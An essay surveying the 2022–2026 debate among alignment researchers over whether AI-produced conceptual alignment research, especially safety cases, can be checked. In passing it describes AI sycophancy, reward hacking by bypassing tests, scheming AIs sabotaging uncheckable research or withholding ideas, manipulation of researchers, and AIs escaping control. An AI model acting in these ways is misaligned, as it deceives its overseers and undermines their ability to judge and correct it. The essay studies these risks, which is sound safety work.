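# Checking AI-produced conceptual alignment research: is verification easier than generation?

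## 2022 to early 2025: is checking research easier than producing it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. AI companies plan to hand much of this research to AI systems, an approach called automated alignment research. The plan is attractive because AI systems could work much faster than human researchers, who may not keep up if AI starts to improve very quickly. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike describing automated researchers that do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

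Suppose the plan works well enough that an AI gives its developers a long argument that the next, more capable system will be safe. The developers need to judge the argument before they build that system, because they might not get a chance to correct a failure. An argument that reads well could still be slop, which is output that looks good to its reader but is wrong or shallow, without any intent to deceive. It could also come from an AI that is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing its own aims, for example by planting a flaw in the research its developers asked for.

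The usual reason for hope is that checking a piece of work (verification) is often much easier than producing it (generation). Finding a number that satisfies x³ − 5x² − 9x − 35 = 0 takes some algebra or searching, but anyone given the answer 7 can confirm it with a line of arithmetic (343 − 245 − 63 − 35 = 0). Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a starker example. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Similarly, a formal proof may take years to find, but a computer can check it line by line without any information about how it was found.

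Leike applies the idea to supervising AI in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person who reads a whole AI-written code base will miss subtle bugs. If a second AI points to a suspected bug, the person only has to decide whether it is one, which is far easier than finding it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods like this, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone.

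### Christiano's claim and the halting program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, argued that humans could not verify what a powerful AI proposed, including its contributions to alignment research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) said he thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that Yudkowsky's claim did not match experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

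A reader asked for examples of things that are easier to check than to produce, and the answer in the comments gave several. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to have it. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it, and someone who has a quantum computer can test it without knowing how to build one. For fuzzier work, such as philosophy papers and alignment ideas, the claim was only that evaluation is "meaningfully easier", and it was openly based on intuition. Objectors pointed out that mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone refuted it. They also argued that in many fields most of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask, which requires expertise.

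Later that year John Wentworth (2022), also an alignment researcher, challenged this intuition in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thought that many people had picked it up from NP, which is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The conjecture that P ≠ NP, still unproved, amounts to the claim that for some of these problems finding a solution is much harder than checking one. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the lesson is only that verification is easier than generation where verification is easy.

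His counterexample is the property of halting, which a program has if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Generating a program that halts is easy, since a beginner can write one that prints a word and stops. Verification means deciding whether a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program would take the text of any program, run the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and do the opposite, looping forever if the checker outputs yes and stopping if it outputs no. When the contrary program is given its own text, whatever the checker outputs about it is false, so no such checker can exist.

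Commenters questioned the relevance of the mathematics, but nobody disputed its correctness. Verification is impossible here only for someone who must handle every possible program without error, and people who commission work don't have to do that. One commenter compared commissioning a program to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Certifying a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer can demand a program together with a proof that it halts, and send both back if the proof is too hard to follow.

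In another example from the thread, producing a number that is the product of exactly two primes is easy, because one can pick two primes and multiply them. Confirming that an unfamiliar number has this property is very hard, because it means factoring the number. If the producer must also supply the two primes, checking becomes easy, as in Cook's case. A further reply narrowed the question to particular outputs. People who supervise an AI have to judge a specific plan or neural network, so they do not need a method that works on every conceivable one. The halting problem therefore bears on AI only if some particular dangerous output is easier for the AI to produce than for people to check.

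A defender of the post expected such outputs wherever there is an adversary, because an adversary looks for cases that fool the checker. Being able to send work back does not help a checker who does not know that anything is wrong with it. The defender argued that peer review seems easy only because journals tolerate reviewers who miss things, and that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation. The critic had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out. The defender still thought people would mostly fail to notice the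 counterexamples even if they were common. In software, this can be tested, because anyone who alleges a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system.

One reader pointed out that confirming a reported bug is easy, but confirming that no bugs remain is hard. Repeatedly finding and fixing bugs never establishes that the code does exactly what it should. Safety arguments are even harder to verify, because nobody can run them to see whether they fail. In place of a proof, an AI can offer only more arguments, so asking it to justify its claims helps only to the extent that people can tell sound arguments from plausible ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) later used the term "conceptual" for research that experiments and formal methods can do little to check.

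### Outsourcing what one does not understand

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, placed the difficulty with the person ordering the work rather than in the work itself. The post opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent. At most two lines can be mutually perpendicular on a flat page, and three in ordinary space. The expert explains that nobody can do what the client wants, but the client comes away thinking it is possible in principle.

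Orders like this can go wrong in at least three ways. The expert may deliver something that looks right but hides its faults, which is probably profitable. Both sides may wrongly believe they have understood each other. Or a well-meaning expert may ignore the muddled instructions and guess wrong about what the client needs. In each case the main obstacle is the client's ignorance, and people who hand alignment research to an AI would be very ignorant clients.

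Commenters objected that this argument proves too much, since people routinely outsource thinking they could not do themselves. They said that most office jobs consist of such work, and that a chief executive can run a company without being able to do its specialised engineering. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind later made a similar argument in *rohinmshah's shortform*. He compares using AI for alignment research to hiring, where employers want people more competent than themselves and have to guard against work that looks good only because they are bad at evaluating it. He thinks the risks are more severe with AI but do not change the basic picture. The comparison has some force, but employers mostly learn whom to trust from work that fails visibly, and the alignment of a superhuman AI may offer few failures that people can survive and learn from.

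Wentworth did not think the client's position was hopeless, and he closed by advising people to improve their own understanding of alignment so that they could check a wider range of work. One commenter suggested outsourcing the checking too and verifying only the plan for it. A reply objected that the client in the sketch needs to stop inventing increasingly indirect schemes and try drawing some lines on paper.

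### "Easier" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), Wentworth looks for a single difference in belief that would explain most of his other disagreements with Christiano. His best guess is that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Wentworth disagrees, citing the objects in his own house as evidence. If he picked one at random, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would expect to find a flaw that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to remove such flaws because buyers do not see them.

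His typical case is ergonomics. A buyer can tell at once that a chair has a backrest and no sharp edges. The sore neck from sitting at an awkward angle to the screen comes much later, and tracing it to its cause takes some thought. Buyers can usually get the properties they can check, but those tend to leave out others that matter. He expects the same problem with alignment research from an AI.

In the comments Wentworth extended this to proofs. Suppose an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He could not verify it, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. This answers the demand for proofs better than the halting example does, because a proof still depends on its premises, and most of the dispute over a claim like "this system is safe"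 would be about the premises.

A commenter who considered Christiano an ally replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. The household goods are evidence against verification being *easy*, but their side's claim was that it is *easier than generation*. Hidden faults in a refrigerator would count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the faults.

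The distinction is correct, but it helps Christiano's side less than it may seem to. Suppose a safety argument would take human researchers a thousand years to produce and a hundred years to check. Checking would be ten times easier, but still far too slow for a company that has to decide within months. Delegation depends on whether people can check the work well enough in the time they have, and comparing the difficulty of checking with that of generation can't settle this.

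The commenter also offered an argument for outsourcing that does not depend on verification being easy. The commenter imagined AIs twice as smart as people, and a next generation four times as smart that somebody has to align. If the existing AIs are misaligned, more research by humans alone is unlikely to change much, and if they are aligned, their help surely improves the odds of aligning the next generation. The argument is weak for an AI that means no harm but produces slop, because its help can still make things worse.

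Others accused Wentworth of moving from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are" without justification. He answered that a single hard-to-verify property is enough to prevent people from outsourcing a system's alignment, if they need the system to have that property in order to survive. His candidates included strategic deception and whether the system's notion of "human" carries over to new situations the way people's does. A critic replied that developers who can detect only some kinds of deception still learn whether their training method tends to produce deceptive systems, and can change the method.

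Christiano did not join the discussion. One commenter said he had stopped publicly discussing AI safety after starting work for the US government. The belief that verification is generally easy is therefore Wentworth's reconstruction of Christiano's view, and another commenter flatly denied that Christiano holds it. Wentworth thought the probability that Christiano was basically right on this point was approximately zero, but he also thought there was a real chance that outsourcing most alignment work would succeed anyway.

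### Slop before scheming

Faults can go unnoticed for a long time. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* listed zeppelins, supersonic transport and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had built and marketed them, and sometimes for decades afterward. In January 2025, Wentworth included this kind of delay in an account of how AI could end in catastrophe. The account appeared in a post against AI control, a line of research on getting useful work from AIs that may be scheming. Abram Demski (2025) quotes the account's central passages in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*.

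In Wentworth's scenario, a company builds the first AI that can dramatically speed up research. Its alignment team sets the AI to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI produces slop, which looks fine at first glance. The team cannot test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking death, and its members do not know what to look for because they have only worked on weaker systems. They conclude that they have solved the problem, let the AI improve itself further, and discover the mistake too late or never. The early AI does not deceive anyone on purpose. Wentworth thinks slop is more likely than scheming to lead to disaster because he expects early systems to be too weak to kill everyone. In his view, stronger successors do that, and the early systems matter mainly for whether they help people work out how to align superintelligence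 first.

Demski, another alignment researcher, found this plausible, partly from experience. When he asked the models of the time to solve a technical problem, they gave him answers that looked right but, on close analysis, assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him, and he needed longer to find the holes in o1's. These are one researcher's impressions, and later models have far surpassed the ones he used. His remedy for mathematics was to ask for a machine-checkable version of the proof and count the attempt as a failure if the model didn't produce one. Conceptual work has no such remedy, so his general worry that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct still applies there.

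Demski proposed that safety researchers work on coherence. A coherent model would apply what it learned in one context to another, put valid reasoning ahead of reaching the desired answer, and recognize the limits of its knowledge. He named logical induction, a formal theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, as a possible starting point. Such work would also make AI more capable, which many safety researchers try to avoid, but Demski argued that safety and capabilities researchers both want to reduce slop.

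A critic in the comments did not find the story coherent. An AI that produces slop is more or less an AI that does not work very well, so the critic asked why its ideas for improving itself would succeed when its ideas for safety fail. The critic also argued that if companies will build superintelligence anyway, it hardly matters whether the early AIs fail by producing convincing nonsense or by saying "I don't know".

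On self-improvement, Demski replied that the immediate effects of a change to a model are easier to check than the long-term ones. Developers can quickly test whether a change makes the model better now, and they discard the changes that do nothing, so the changes that cause trouble are the ones that appear to work. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose nearly all enthusiasm over the next few hours, and he expected the same to happen with later tools over months or years. His case depends on it being much better for an early AI to say "I don't know" than to produce convincing slop. He conceded that if the leading companies would not care whether their own AI thought it safe to proceed, it would be a bad idea to share with them almost any insight that makes AI more capable.

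## April 2025: Carlsmith on research that can only be judged by thinking about it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in April 2025, Joe Carlsmith divided alignment research by the kinds of check available. Participants in the earlier dispute had mostly treated all of it as equally hard to check. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, presented the argument that month in a talk at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He thought people had "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but expected one part of it to be much harder to judge than the rest.

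Carlsmith's immediate goal is an alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"), a term he adapts from Leike for an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He considers this a better target than superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, and he assumes that some weaker systems that are no harder to align would be too. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, which would give them fast help with the remaining work. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly.

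The lower target also makes checking easier, because people only have to evaluate work comparable to that of their best colleagues. They could let the AI's research run ahead while they review it, rather than hand everything over, and intervene if they find a problem in time.

Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to also be capable of top-level alignment research. He therefore worries mainly about elicitation, which means getting an AI to do the best work it can. Developers do this by training the AI on evaluations of its work, or by trying different methods and keeping those that seem to improve the work. Both approaches require developers to tell good work from bad.

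Carlsmith first describes three ways evaluation can fail without scheming. One is sycophancy, where the AI gets evaluators to approve of bad work by playing to their biases, for instance by giving researchers a plan that fits their favourite theory. Another is reward hacking, where the AI cheats its way to a good score, for instance by bypassing the tests its code is supposed to pass. The third, which he calls cluelessness, is when the evaluators cannot tell what to think of the output.

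### Three kinds of work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge what he calls "number go up" work by whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Much of the research that makes AI more capable is like this, as is some alignment research. For example, developers who want a model to flatter its users less can measure how often it flatters them before and after a change in training.

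In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. These questions take judgement, but further experiments can show that the judgement was wrong. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, because mathematicians can reliably check each other's work. One of his alignment examples is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Anyone who doubts an explanation of this result can change the training data and see what happens. Carlsmith calls such work empirical alignment research. He thinks it is in some ways better placed than biology or neuroscience, since researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals directly and run experiments at computer speed.

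The remaining kind is conceptual research, which has neither strong experimental feedback nor formal methods. People judge it by thinking and arguing about it, and they have to act before they find out whether they were right. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. An important example in alignment is the safety case, which uses many sources of evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to build or use.

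Under this definition, whether research is conceptual depends on the checks available, not on how much abstract thinking it took. Carlsmith uses relativity as an example. Einstein's theory was a major conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but it does not count as conceptual research here because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. The same idea can also change category over time. In 2018 researchers proposed supervising AI by having AI systems debate each other. Carlsmith counts this as conceptual work because people could not yet test it properly, though someone proposing it for the first time today could run the experiment.

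Formal proofs are not conceptual research in this sense either, but choosing what to prove often is. A computer can confirm that a theorem about "agents" follows from a definition of "agent", but people have to decide whether the definition captures what they were worried about. They have to judge the premises of Wentworth's refrigerator proof in the same way.

### The evidence that conceptual work is harder to judge

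Carlsmith's evidence is mainly historical. Scientists have reached wide agreement on many questions, while disagreement in philosophy, politics and futurism is common and persistent. Alignment researchers disagree in the same way. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Both were honest humans, and people still could not work out who was right.

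Carlsmith thinks people find it harder to make progress or resolve disputes where feedback is worse than in other sciences. His examples are neuroscience, where experimental access to the brain is limited, economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments, and theories in physics that make no testable predictions. These intermediate cases are more persuasive than a simple contrast between physics and philosophy, which would be weak evidence because questions tend to stop being considered philosophy once somebody finds a good way to settle them.

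However, Carlsmith adds that analytic philosophers often agree about what counts as good work, such as a novel argument or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the answer. Developers who want an alignment MVP can therefore start without knowing the truth, as long as they can recognise work of top human quality, get the AI to produce it, and then use a great deal of it to approach the truth. He still regards the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

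The caveat also helps less with safety cases than with philosophy papers. A philosopher can admire an argument for a conclusion they think is false, but a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system needs the safety case's conclusion to be true. Carlsmith acknowledges a related problem. If experts would still disagree about alignment after vastly more research, some of the people making critical decisions could remain wrong, and an alignment MVP might not be enough to save them.

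Carlsmith does not claim to know that conceptual work will be harder to automate in practice. In April 2025 he already thought the leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work has the advantage of not requiring anyone to wait for experiments.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith calls judging a piece of work directly "output-focused" evaluation. When people cannot tell from the work whether it is right, they can ask how far to trust whoever produced it, which is "process-focused" evaluation. For example, someone assessing a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements combine the two kinds of evaluation.

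He illustrates this with a police investigator who hears an alibi from a murder suspect called Bob. The investigator believes Bob's account of the night of the murder, partly because it is detailed and consistent and partly because Bob is assumed to be incapable of inventing such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have invented it, so it would be much weaker evidence of his innocence.

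Human researchers often benefit from assumptions of this kind. A manager's code review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review still works if the manager has good reason to believe that the employee is not hiding any. People usually have such evidence about their colleagues, but they may not have it about an AI. Experts could therefore be good enough at judging each other's alignment research but not an AI's, even if the AI's work looks just as good. This difference also weakens Shah's comparison with hiring.

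Developers can try to improve both kinds of evaluation. To judge outputs, they can use scalable oversight, which includes splitting a task into parts and having AI systems argue both sides of a question. Carlsmith is unsure how much this can help. He doubts that a giant team of average workers from an online task marketplace could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how cleverly the work was divided or how many AI debates they listened to. Human experts might likewise be unable to evaluate research far beyond their own level, which is another reason to aim only for an alignment MVP.

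Developers can judge the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Suppose they can check physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They can train the AI on difficulty one, test it on difficulty two, and treat the result as evidence about difficulty three. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning or internal workings could add evidence about whether it is trying to do the task well.

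A scheming AI would undermine this inference, because it could do honest work on the first two levels and sabotage the third. It could also withhold good research. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and he hoped that the first alignment MVPs might not scheme either. If they did and developers could not prevent it, the checks on the research itself would have to be strong enough to catch deliberate sabotage. He thinks this is more feasible for empirical than for conceptual work, although he notes that even physicists have little practice at it. Einstein could have withheld his best ideas, and it is an open question whether he could have convinced his colleagues of a false theory while they were watching for one.

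### Reasons for comfort, and their limits

All of these problems also arise outside alignment. Companies want AI to find cancer treatments, design products and devise business strategies, and they will need to tell whether the results are good. Reward hacking and sycophancy also hinder efforts to make AI more capable. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, and he expects some of the resulting methods to work for alignment research.

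He sees several limits to this reassurance. If a reward-hacking AI ruins a training run, the company loses some time and money and tries again, but there may be no second try if a sycophantic AI writes a safety case with a critical flaw. The commercial solutions may also arrive too late, because a company could automate AI development first and leave biology until its systems are much more powerful and perhaps more likely to scheme. Finally, biologists can usually test an AI's doubtful ideas in a laboratory, so methods that are good enough for biology may still fail on work that nobody can test.

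### Empirical research first

Carlsmith's proposed way out is to start with the part that people can judge. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, and then have those AI systems run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, including the evaluation of conceptual work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contains several designs for such experiments, all of which need a known answer that someone doesn't have:

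- Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who could not judge string theory on their own, would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help.
- Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people catch the mistakes when AI helps them.
- Developers could withhold recent events from a model and test whether an oversight method gets accurate forecasts out of it. A more exotic version replaces real history with a simulated society, which researchers can run forward to see what happens.

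These experiments could expose a bad method. If people with AI assistance still can't find a planted mistake, nobody should rely on the same kind of assistance for a safety case. Success would be harder to interpret. Physicists can use mathematics to check claims in string theory, but that may not be possible for a safety case. Researchers can also plant only the mistakes they know how to make, and noticing a faulty step is different from noticing that something decisive is missing, as Wentworth's objection to the essay pointed out. Forecasting is probably the closest match, because it involves real conceptual judgement that events later prove right or wrong. But a good record of forecasting next year's events is only modest evidence that someone's judgements about the first superintelligence will be right.

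### Is the plan circular?

The plan appears to need conceptual alignment research to build the AI that will do conceptual alignment research. Whether this is a problem depends on how much each stage needs. Carlsmith assumes that reaching safe superintelligence will take a lot of this research from people and AI systems, although he finds many of the usual arguments for this inconclusive. One such argument is that superintelligence requires the kind of deep understanding that engineers have of rockets. He responds by asking how much of the research behind rockets or nuclear reactors could not be checked by experiment or formal methods. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances of this kind, and that they mainly need far more of the empirical work they are already doing.

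Carlsmith answers the charge of circularity with an analogy: a company does not have to make great progress in physics to build an AI that can do physics, so it may not have to make great progress in conceptual alignment research to build an AI that can do that. This seems right about building the AI, but it is less helpful on how the company would know that it had succeeded. People can check whether an AI physicist is any good by testing its predictions, but they cannot test a conceptual researcher's most important claims in time. The company would have to rely on the oversight experiments, and somebody would have to make a conceptual judgement about whether success in those experiments carries over to the real case.

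Carlsmith accepts a version of this. He says that a safety case for an alignment MVP is at least partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. He hopes people can do this without much AI help, and notes that safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power involve the same kind of judgement. The plan therefore avoids vicious circularity, but it still depends on human conceptual judgement at the point where a mistake would do the most harm.

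Carlsmith's plan may also count some conceptual work as empirical. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) keeps the split between empirical and conceptual research but groups the design of benchmarks and other measures with conceptual work. He says this design work is often the hardest part of empirical research, and he can easily imagine AI automating everything else first. For example, the automated researchers in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) worked on problems that public benchmarks already measured. Carlsmith's plan needs good new tests of oversight, so if Cotton-Barratt is right, people may have to design more of them than the plan suggests.

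### Carlsmith's later essays

Carlsmith has kept the main argument in his later writing. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025), published in August, sets out a four-step picture of how to stop an AI from going rogue. The first step is to make the AI follow instructions in situations where it could not do serious harm, and to evaluate accurately whether it follows them. He calls the viability of scalable oversight a key open question here, so the problem of evaluation is still unresolved, as it was in the April essay. He also promises to discuss AIs that do "human-like philosophy".

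Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design Claude's character and constitution (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He published the April and August essays before joining Anthropic, which has a direct interest in the answer, and the 2026 essays afterwards. In the 2026 essays, he says he speaks only for himself.

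The promised essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, came out in January 2026. It is about how AI systems will extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would do this on reflection, and he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it that way. He treats this as another case of eliciting good conceptual research, and he still wants to automate empirical work first.

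Carlsmith adds a ranking of conceptual research by how hard it is to check. Forecasts and safety cases are hard to check because the facts become known too late, but people can at least grade older forecasts, or safety cases for less dangerous systems. In ethics they never get this kind of feedback, and there may be no correct answer apart from the one that humans would endorse. Carlsmith also suggests, though he admits this is more controversial, that an AI could help build robust safety cases without having very human-like motivations or ways of reasoning. If so, developers could put off many of the hardest philosophical questions until they have trustworthy AI to help with them.

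He makes an exception for manipulation. Advanced AI systems will probably be able to manipulate the researchers who work with them, and it is often unclear where legitimate persuasion ends. An AI that is trying to behave well cannot always settle this by asking people, because it may foresee that their answer will depend on how it words the question. Manipulation matters for checking as well as for ethics, because the people who judge an AI's safety case will often depend on AI systems to explain it, and the explanation could determine their verdict.

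Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) treats alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research, as the main use of the time gained by slowing AI development. He thinks the safety case for an AI that could kill everyone should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear safety standards. An outside certifier would have less to gain from a favourable answer than the company, but would have no better way than the company's experts to test the conceptual parts of the case.

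## 2025: Wentworth's objection that omissions cannot be checked, and the replies

Wentworth answered Carlsmith in the comments under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He thought Carlsmith had missed how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress, and gave an example from the week before. He had wanted to know how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. He found figures of about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others.

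As far as Wentworth could tell, the lower figure came from timing how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells and assuming that it disappears mainly because cells reabsorb it. He thinks the chemical mostly drifts out of the gap instead. If so, the 1-millisecond figure accurately measures how quickly the chemical leaves the gap, but not how quickly cells reabsorb it.

He imagined a scientist called Emma, who ignores conceptual questions and changes her mind only about things she can test. Emma suspects that one of the measurements is faulty, so she repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. Most of the other methods she tries give about 10 milliseconds, but she still gets 1 millisecond whenever she repeats the experiment that first gave it. She concludes that biology is messy and that results sometimes depend on the method. She never thinks of the assumption,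 and she would not find it in the original papers, because their authors did not notice they were making it. Wentworth expected some of the empirical alignment research that Carlsmith had praised to have the same fault, though he did not know which.

He concluded that developers cannot get a good AI scientist by training it mainly on experimental feedback, unless that training also happens to make it good at conceptual work. He also concluded that companies will have a commercial reason to make AI good at conceptual work, since science needs it.

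Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but by his definition, a claim that people can test is not conceptual research. If an AI suggested that the 1-millisecond figure measured the wrong thing, biologists could plausibly test this, for example by blocking reabsorption with a drug and seeing whether the gap still clears in a millisecond.

This works once somebody has made the suggestion, but in Emma's case nobody had. Wentworth accepted the definition but rejected the rest. He suspected that Carlsmith was relying on the old argument about generation and verification, which says that if people can verify a new idea when they see it, they can reward an AI for producing more such ideas. Wentworth thought this might work for a very capable AI, which would find whatever verifiable ideas there were. He was much more doubtful about an AI of roughly human ability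 that gets a realistic amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### When the answer is "nothing is missing"

Wentworth then described asking an automated researcher whether a paper or analysis is missing key conceptual pieces, a question he would "consider extremely important." He can usually check a missing piece that the AI names, but if it answers that the paper looks good, he can't check that nothing is missing. He had already run into this problem with language models, which were too sycophantic to mention the conceptual confusion in analyses he showed them.

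Software bugs have the same asymmetry, but the problem is especially serious for a safety case. Suppose developers list nine ways a new system could be dangerous and correctly rule out each one. Every sentence in their safety case may be true, and the system may still be dangerous in a tenth way. Reading the document more carefully won't help much, because it contains no faulty step to find.

A paper that passes a critic's check may still omit something decisive, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that half of all papers have such an omission, and that the critic notices it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. Out of 200 papers, the critic passes all 100 complete ones and 100 × (1 − *d*) of the others. The share of passed papers with a decisive omission is therefore (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

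- With *d* = 0.2, the critic passes 80 incomplete papers along with the 100 complete ones, so the chance of an omission is 44%.
- With *d* = 0.6, the chance is 29%.
- With *d* = 0.9, the chance is 9%.

The reader started at 50%, so approval from the weakest critic hardly changes that estimate. All three critics give the same answer, so the reader cannot tell from it how good the critic is. The value of the verdict therefore depends on how well the reader knows *d*, and also on how common omissions are to begin with. If nine papers in ten omit something decisive, which is not absurd for a young field, a pass from the middle critic still leaves a 78% chance of an omission. Asking more critics helps only to the extent that they miss different omissions.

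Developers can estimate *d* by removing a decisive consideration from good papers and counting how often the critic notices. The estimate will probably be too high, because whoever removes a consideration has to know about it, and the critic may know about it for the same reason. The most important natural omissions are considerations nobody in the field has thought of.

For the other half of the asymmetry, Wentworth claims that people can usually check a missing piece once an AI names it. This claim is also less secure in alignment than in biology. Biologists can check with the drug experiment, but alignment researchers might agree that a consideration is absent and still argue for years about whether it matters.

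### Training, and the human standard

Wentworth later restated his worry. If developers train an AI to produce conceptual insights that people can verify, he asked, how would they verify that it isn't missing lots of things all the time?

Another commenter hoped that developers could train the AI to cover everything well by rewarding it heavily for raising useful considerations. Failing that, it might be enough if the AI raised the considerations it already knew well enough to use, or if it was not much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. The commenter thought the problem was only somewhat worse for conceptual work than for other work, because feedback on conceptual work is harder to get.

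Wentworth replied that "hope" is a good general term for plans that depend on an assumption nobody can verify. He added that heavy reinforcement learning already tended to produce models that game their reward, and he expected this to get worse as models became more capable.

The comparison with human researchers is probably the most useful of these suggestions, because people can measure it by giving the same drafts to an AI and to human experts and comparing what each raises. An AI that did as well as the best experts would meet Carlsmith's standard for an alignment MVP. The safety case could still fail if the experts and the AI all overlooked the same thing.

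Another commenter thought that Carlsmith's inference from an AI's record on easier problems to its work on hard ones could fail even without scheming. On problems that people can check only by their own judgement, good research and research that merely looks good to them may earn the same marks, so the AI could learn to produce either. If it learned to produce research that merely looks good, it would do well on the easier problems and fail unnoticed on the hard ones. This worry applies well to omissions, since an AI loses no marks for leaving out something that its evaluators have also overlooked.

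Another comment was about the alignment MVP, whose work would include checking that the pieces of the research add up to a workable plan. The commenter worried about an unintentional "shell game" over which work has to happen before the MVP exists and which can wait. Carlsmith replied that his argument still holds if the MVP has to make and pursue long-term plans. He also denied that an AI needs long-term goals to judge a long-term plan, because it could spend five minutes judging the plan in exchange for a piece of candy.

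In the same discussion, the commenter questioned the assumption that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research. He thought a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith conceded that there might be a range of ability in which AIs could escape control but not do such research, though he was not focused on that case. If there is, the first dangerous systems could arrive while the available AI critics are still poor at noticing what a safety case leaves out.

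### Is this worse for alignment than for other research?

Carlsmith asked why this should be harder than other research that companies want to automate. If the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas, he saw little difference between getting it to raise a missing consideration and getting it to suggest a better neural network design. In both cases, people can check the suggestions they receive. General pessimism about reinforcement learning is not an answer to his question, because it applies to both.

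Wentworth roughly agreed. He expected that if reinforcement learning does not make AI good at conceptual work, it will not make AI very good at normal science either. Some other method would then be needed for both, and the resulting AIs might differ so much from language models that many other expectations about them would also be wrong. Carlsmith thought this was fair. But until someone knows what that method will be, Carlsmith would by default expect alignment research to be about as hard to automate as other sophisticated work, leaving scheming aside. He thought the difficulty of evaluating alignment research was some reason to expect it to be harder.

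By this point they disagreed less than at the start. But the comparison with architectures ignores what each kind of research is for. A company can use an AI's good architecture suggestions without knowing what else the AI might have suggested, while one that relies on a safety case needs to know whether anything decisive is missing.

One commenter thought Carlsmith should have replaced his three categories of work with a single scale from easy to hard to verify. The commenter argued that people judge ideas either by new external evidence or by their own sense of what is plausible and consistent. In biology, people with good judgement often work out the answer early from hints, then collect increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics in geology. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold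 them can gain senior positions and hire others like themselves.

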